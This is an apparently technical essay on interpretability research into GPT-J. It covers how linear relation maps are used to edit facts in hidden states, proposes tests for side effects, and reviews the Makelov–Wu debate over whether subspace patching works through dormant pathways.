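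GPT-J may be treating the verb as "walk", or it may still be treating it as "close" and getting the past tense wrong. The text doesn't show which, since it continues with "read". Asking for the "-ing" form under the same edit would help, because "walking" would point to the first explanation and "closing" to the second. The Siri text is similarly ambiguous. Google Maps may come up because GPT-J associates it with Google, or because the target came from the prompt about Google Maps.

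Hernandez and colleagues conclude from reading such texts that the edits preserve fluency. This is a low bar, which the "walked" text also clears.

### What the published tests leave out

The success rates cover one attribute, in one wording, for one token. Editing was not the main interest of Hernandez and colleagues, and they did not measure how edits affect the subject's other attributes.

The experiments used several wordings, but with a new map estimated for each one. The stable scores therefore show that the method works under each wording, but not that an edit computed for "plays the" would still give "guitar" after "is famous for playing the". It probably would in many cases, since the maps predict about equally well from a state that GPT-J computed with no relation in its context.

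If the name comes up again in a longer text, GPT-J computes a new state for the second "Davis", starting from an unedited embedding. This token can attend to the edited state only in the layers after the edit, so the model may predict the trumpet again and contradict the earlier text. A continuation of six or seven words is too short to show this.

### A test set for side effects

The country relations would be a good place to start. The dataset covers capitals, largest cities, languages and currencies, and edits to all four succeed at least 98% of the time on GPT-J. One could change Turkey's capital from Ankara to Beijing, using China as the source of the target, and then ask about Turkey's other attributes:

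| Question about Turkey | If only the capital changes | If Turkey becomes China | If the edit inserts "Beijing" everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, in other words | Beijing | Beijing | Beijing |
| Where the government sits | Beijing | Beijing | Beijing |
| Largest city | Istanbul | Shanghai | Beijing |
| Currency | lira | yuan | Beijing |
| Language | Turkish | Chinese | Beijing |

This takes little compute because GPT-J's state at "Turkey" depends only on the text up to that point, so one edited state can be reused for every question that begins with the same words. The prompts should leave out the usual demonstrations, because a list of countries and capitals would itself push GPT-J towards answering "Beijing".

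The edit should be compared with the unedited model, a random vector of the same length, and full substitution with China's state. Full substitution shows which answers depend on the state at "Turkey". If it leaves the currency at "lira", then the edit leaving it there too is not evidence of selectivity. A fair selectivity score would be the share of other attributes that the edit preserves, counting only those that full substitution changes.

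The capitals relation has 24 countries. Using eight to estimate the map leaves 16, which give 240 ordered pairs and 720 answers about the three other attributes. The four relations don't list exactly the same countries, so some of these answers would have to come from outside the dataset. Removing pairs that share an attribute and facts that GPT-J gets wrong will leave fewer usable answers. The answers are not independent, so the error bars should come from resampling countries instead of pairs.

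The question about the government's seat instead tests whether facts that depend on the capital change with it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, studied this for edits to a model's weights. They trained small transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families. If an edit gives someone a new spouse, the new spouse should also be married to that person and become a parent of the children. In some models these related facts changed too, but in others only the edited fact did, so a successful edit does not show that the facts that depend on it have changed.

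The reverse question has no direct equivalent for the edit to GPT-J. The prompt "Beijing is the capital of" doesn't contain the word "Turkey", so the edit has no subject state to change.

### Why edits work where the map predicts badly

Edits succeed more often than the map predicts correctly in nearly every relation, and for some the gap is very large:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Edit success |
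|---|---|---|
| Task and the tool for it | 29% | 76% |
| City and its country | 44% | 89% |
| Food and its country of origin | 51% | 97% |
| Occupation and place of work | 55% | 94% |
| Country and currency | 58% | 98% |

If Hernandez and colleagues are right that an incomplete linear approximation can still be good enough for editing, the 98% result for currencies is evidence that the currency map captures part of how GPT-J gets from a country to its currency.

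The edit may succeed simply because finding a direction is easier than predicting an answer. To predict Japan's currency, the map has to produce "yen" from Japan's state in one linear step, with the right constant and slope. As with CEOs, the edit starts from an object state that already contains the answer, and only has to move the subject state into the region where GPT-J gives that answer. The remaining layers still run and may correct a state that is slightly off.

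Some of the gap also comes from the slope factor, which affects the map's predictions but not the edit. A poorly chosen slope factor widens the gap, but this increase isn't evidence about the matrix W.

Both readings could be partly right, but they imply different results for edits that use a matrix estimated for something else. If the currency map captures how GPT-J retrieves currencies, edits computed with it should succeed clearly more often than edits computed from a neutral prompt such as "{} is known for". If the neutral matrix worked equally well, the 98% would show only that GPT-J's answers depend on the country's state and that its derivatives indicate how to change that state. Nobody has published this comparison.

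A model can handle a relation in an orderly way even when a linear map predicts it poorly. Kim and colleagues estimated relation maps from derivatives in one of their best models, which inferred over 98% of the parents left out of its training data. The maps scored close to the one in three expected from guessing within the right family. A different structure, which gives each relation a matrix M and scores a subject and an object together as sᵀMo, reached over 95% in the middle layers. Transposing M gives the reverse relation. Kim and colleagues did not invert the linear maps to make edits. If such edits worked, they would clearly show that a map can steer a model while describing it poorly.

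### Does each relation have its own map?

Christ and colleagues found that some maps worked well on the subjects of other relations, so they described the maps as extractors of general properties. They checked this with a larger set of 79 relations, many of which overlap on purpose. Maps whose answer is a country, such as those from a landmark to its country and from a language to a country that mainly speaks it, worked on one another's subjects. So did the maps for antonyms of adjectives and nouns. The map for the gender associated with an occupation even beat the map for character traits on the latter's own subjects. The same groups appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

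Relations that shared a label did not always form a block. Relations about gender split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for people's names. Relations about age had nothing in common. Another block contained relations whose answer is already part of the subject's name, such as a theorem named after a mathematician, so the map only has to copy the answer.

The compact structure that Christ and colleagues trained to replace the 47 separate matrices, in work presented at NeurIPS 2025, is a tensor network, a set of arrays that multiply together to give the matrix for any chosen relation. In its simplest form, the network works in three steps:

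1. A matrix shared by all relations reduces the subject state from 4,096 numbers to a much shorter list.
2. A small matrix specific to the relation transforms this list.
3. A second shared matrix expands the result back to 4,096 numbers.

At the sizes Christ and colleagues tried, a network with under a million parameters can keep at most 100 numbers about the subject, and every relation uses the same 100. If GPT-J's later layers also get information about a subject through a small set of shared directions, an edit to one attribute would change the input for others. This is an inference, since they tested only decoding. They also trained the compressed maps to give the right answers, so the shared directions may come more from that training than from GPT-J.

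Outside arithmetic, the network rarely produced a good map for a relation left out of its training, and did so only when the training set contained a relation so similar that the two maps were interchangeable. After the network was trained on arithmetic operations such as adding 6 or subtracting 13, its maps for unseen operations were right 96% of the time.

In the original dataset, most maps do poorly on other relations' subjects. These tests used the whole map, including its constant, so they don't show that an edit to one attribute will leave the rest alone. The constant in a capital map will tend to make it output capitals even when the correct answers are currencies. The map would fail that test even if its matrix were identical to that of the currency map. The edit uses only the matrix, so the matrix and the constant need separate tests.

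### Exchanging the matrices of two relations

Rohweder and colleagues provide such a test on OLMo-3-7B. Besides the exchange between capitals and largest cities, they tried one between athletes' sports and positions, and they also took matrices from the neutral prompt "{} is known for". Each relation kept its own constant. The table shows how many answers were right:

| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Paired relation's matrix | Neutral matrix | Constant alone |
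|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the largest-city matrix, the capital map gives 12 capitals, 11 of which it also gave with its own matrix. The largest-city map has a larger drop when it uses the capital matrix, from 12 cities to 8. With a matrix from a prompt about currencies, the two maps give 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The matrices therefore overlap a lot but are not identical, and those for closely related questions overlap more than those for distant ones.

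The neutral matrix contributes information about the particular subject. When Rohweder and colleagues applied it to a different subject's state, the score fell to or below that of the constant alone.

The samples are small, and Rohweder and colleagues chose the slope factor after looking at some of the same subjects. The father and mother relations would be a harder test because both answers are people's names, but the maps for those relations almost never give the right name even before an edit.

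If the matrix mostly describes the country and the constant specifies which attribute is being asked about, an edit that drops the constant contains little that is specific to capitals. Changing Turkey's capital to Beijing might then work by making the model's representation of Turkey more like that of China, which could also change Turkey's largest city and currency. That would fit the "walked" example, but it is an inference, because Rohweder and colleagues made no edits. Two matrices that predict the same capitals may also produce quite different edits, because inversion gives more weight to the smaller singular values.

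The target difference o′ − o may also keep an edit specific, since it comes from two prompts about capitals. Combining this difference with the largest-city matrix could separate its influence from the matrix's. If the edit still gave "Beijing" as the capital and left Istanbul as the largest city, the specificity would come from the target difference.

### Success through a normally inactive pathway

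Even an edit with no side effects might work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raise this objection to subspace patching, which replaces a hidden state only along chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. They illustrate it with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

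h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose x is 1 and the experimenter patches in a run where x is 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch spreads that difference over both units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the right output for x = 5, but the patch did not change the third unit, which normally carries the number.

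They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". It partly relies on which name came first, so Makelov and colleagues patched in states from the same sentence with the names in the other order. They measured how much of the right name's lead each patch removed, where 100% means that the two names come out level on average:

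| Where the direction lies | Patch along the direction | Same, without the part that later computation ignores | Patch of the whole state there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the layer 8 MLP | 47% | 14% | −8% |
| Hidden state after layer 8, found by training | 141% | 128% | 124% |
| Hidden state after layer 8, from a gradient | 112% | 106% | 124% |

The direction inside the MLP is suspicious because most of its effect depends on a component that cannot influence the output by itself, and because patching the whole MLP has no such effect. Neither of the two directions in the full hidden state has either problem. Makelov and colleagues also found a working direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

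The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction inside an MLP could change the model's predicted location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome, but removing the ignored component eliminated the effect.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to the tiny network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the correct one. Removing the component that the output ignores changes the unit's direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct unit appears to fail the check.

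That result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the usual definition of subspace patching requires, gives 5 again. The suspicious direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than the third unit. Either way, the check does not distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network.

More broadly, Wu and colleagues argue in their reply that the region of states produced by real inputs need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. They therefore expect even good directions to contain an ignored component. They also regard the MLP result in GPT-2 Small as a failure to find anything, since the patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4% of cases. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of concern in their own paper, arguing that several components often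 contribute to the same task, so one that shifts half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues are most convincing about the factual experiment, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the source's answer, and many directions can probably do that. They recommend fitting each direction on many examples and testing it on others.

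### How far this applies to the relation map

The edit to GPT-J avoids the most suspicious features of the MLP case. It changes the full hidden state, where Makelov and colleagues advise working. Full substitution succeeds about as often as the edit, whereas patching the whole MLP in GPT-2 Small achieved nothing. The gradient-based direction that passed their checks is the published direction most similar to this edit, which is also computed from derivatives. However, that gradient covers only a short, nearly linear path to a few attention heads, while the instrument map covers 19 layers.

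Using derivatives also rules out half of the mechanism. A direction that the output ignores has a singular value of zero, and the low-rank pseudoinverse leaves it out. It doesn't rule out the dormant half, as the tiny network shows. The derivative of y with respect to the hidden units is (0, 2, 1), so the shortest edit that raises y from 1 to 5 is

Δh = (0, 1.6, 0.8)

This gives the right output, but 3.2 of the output's total change of 4 comes from the second hidden unit, which is never active in normal use. The true difference between the two hidden states is (4, 0, 4). The edit favours the second unit because the output is most sensitive to it. Derivatives measure how the output would respond to a change, but not whether real inputs ever produce that change.

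The same could happen in GPT-J, since the edit is the shortest one that reaches its target under the map. To check, one could measure how widely real musicians' states vary along each of the directions v₁ to vₖ. If the edit moves Miles Davis's state far outside that range along some direction, and fails when the component along that direction is removed, it probably depends on a dormant pathway.

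A modified edit could also take normal variation into account. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the subject states, which records how much they vary in each direction and which directions vary together. Then

Δs = ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)†(o′ − o)

reaches the same target while preferring directions in which real subjects differ. In the tiny network it gives (4, 0, 4), exactly the true difference. On GPT-J, a few hundred musicians are too few to estimate a 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix well, so Σ would need some regularization or states from many more people.

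Wu and colleagues' criticism about fitting to one pair applies only in part. W comes from eight example musicians and is used for hundreds of other pairs, which is much closer to the test they recommend. But every edit also uses the object state of its own source subject, so part of the answer comes from the pair under test. The edit could therefore succeed across many pairs by returning the source's answer. Inserting that object state directly gives poor results, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A stricter test would replace o′ with the average object state of other guitarists, so that nothing in the edit came from Cat Stevens.
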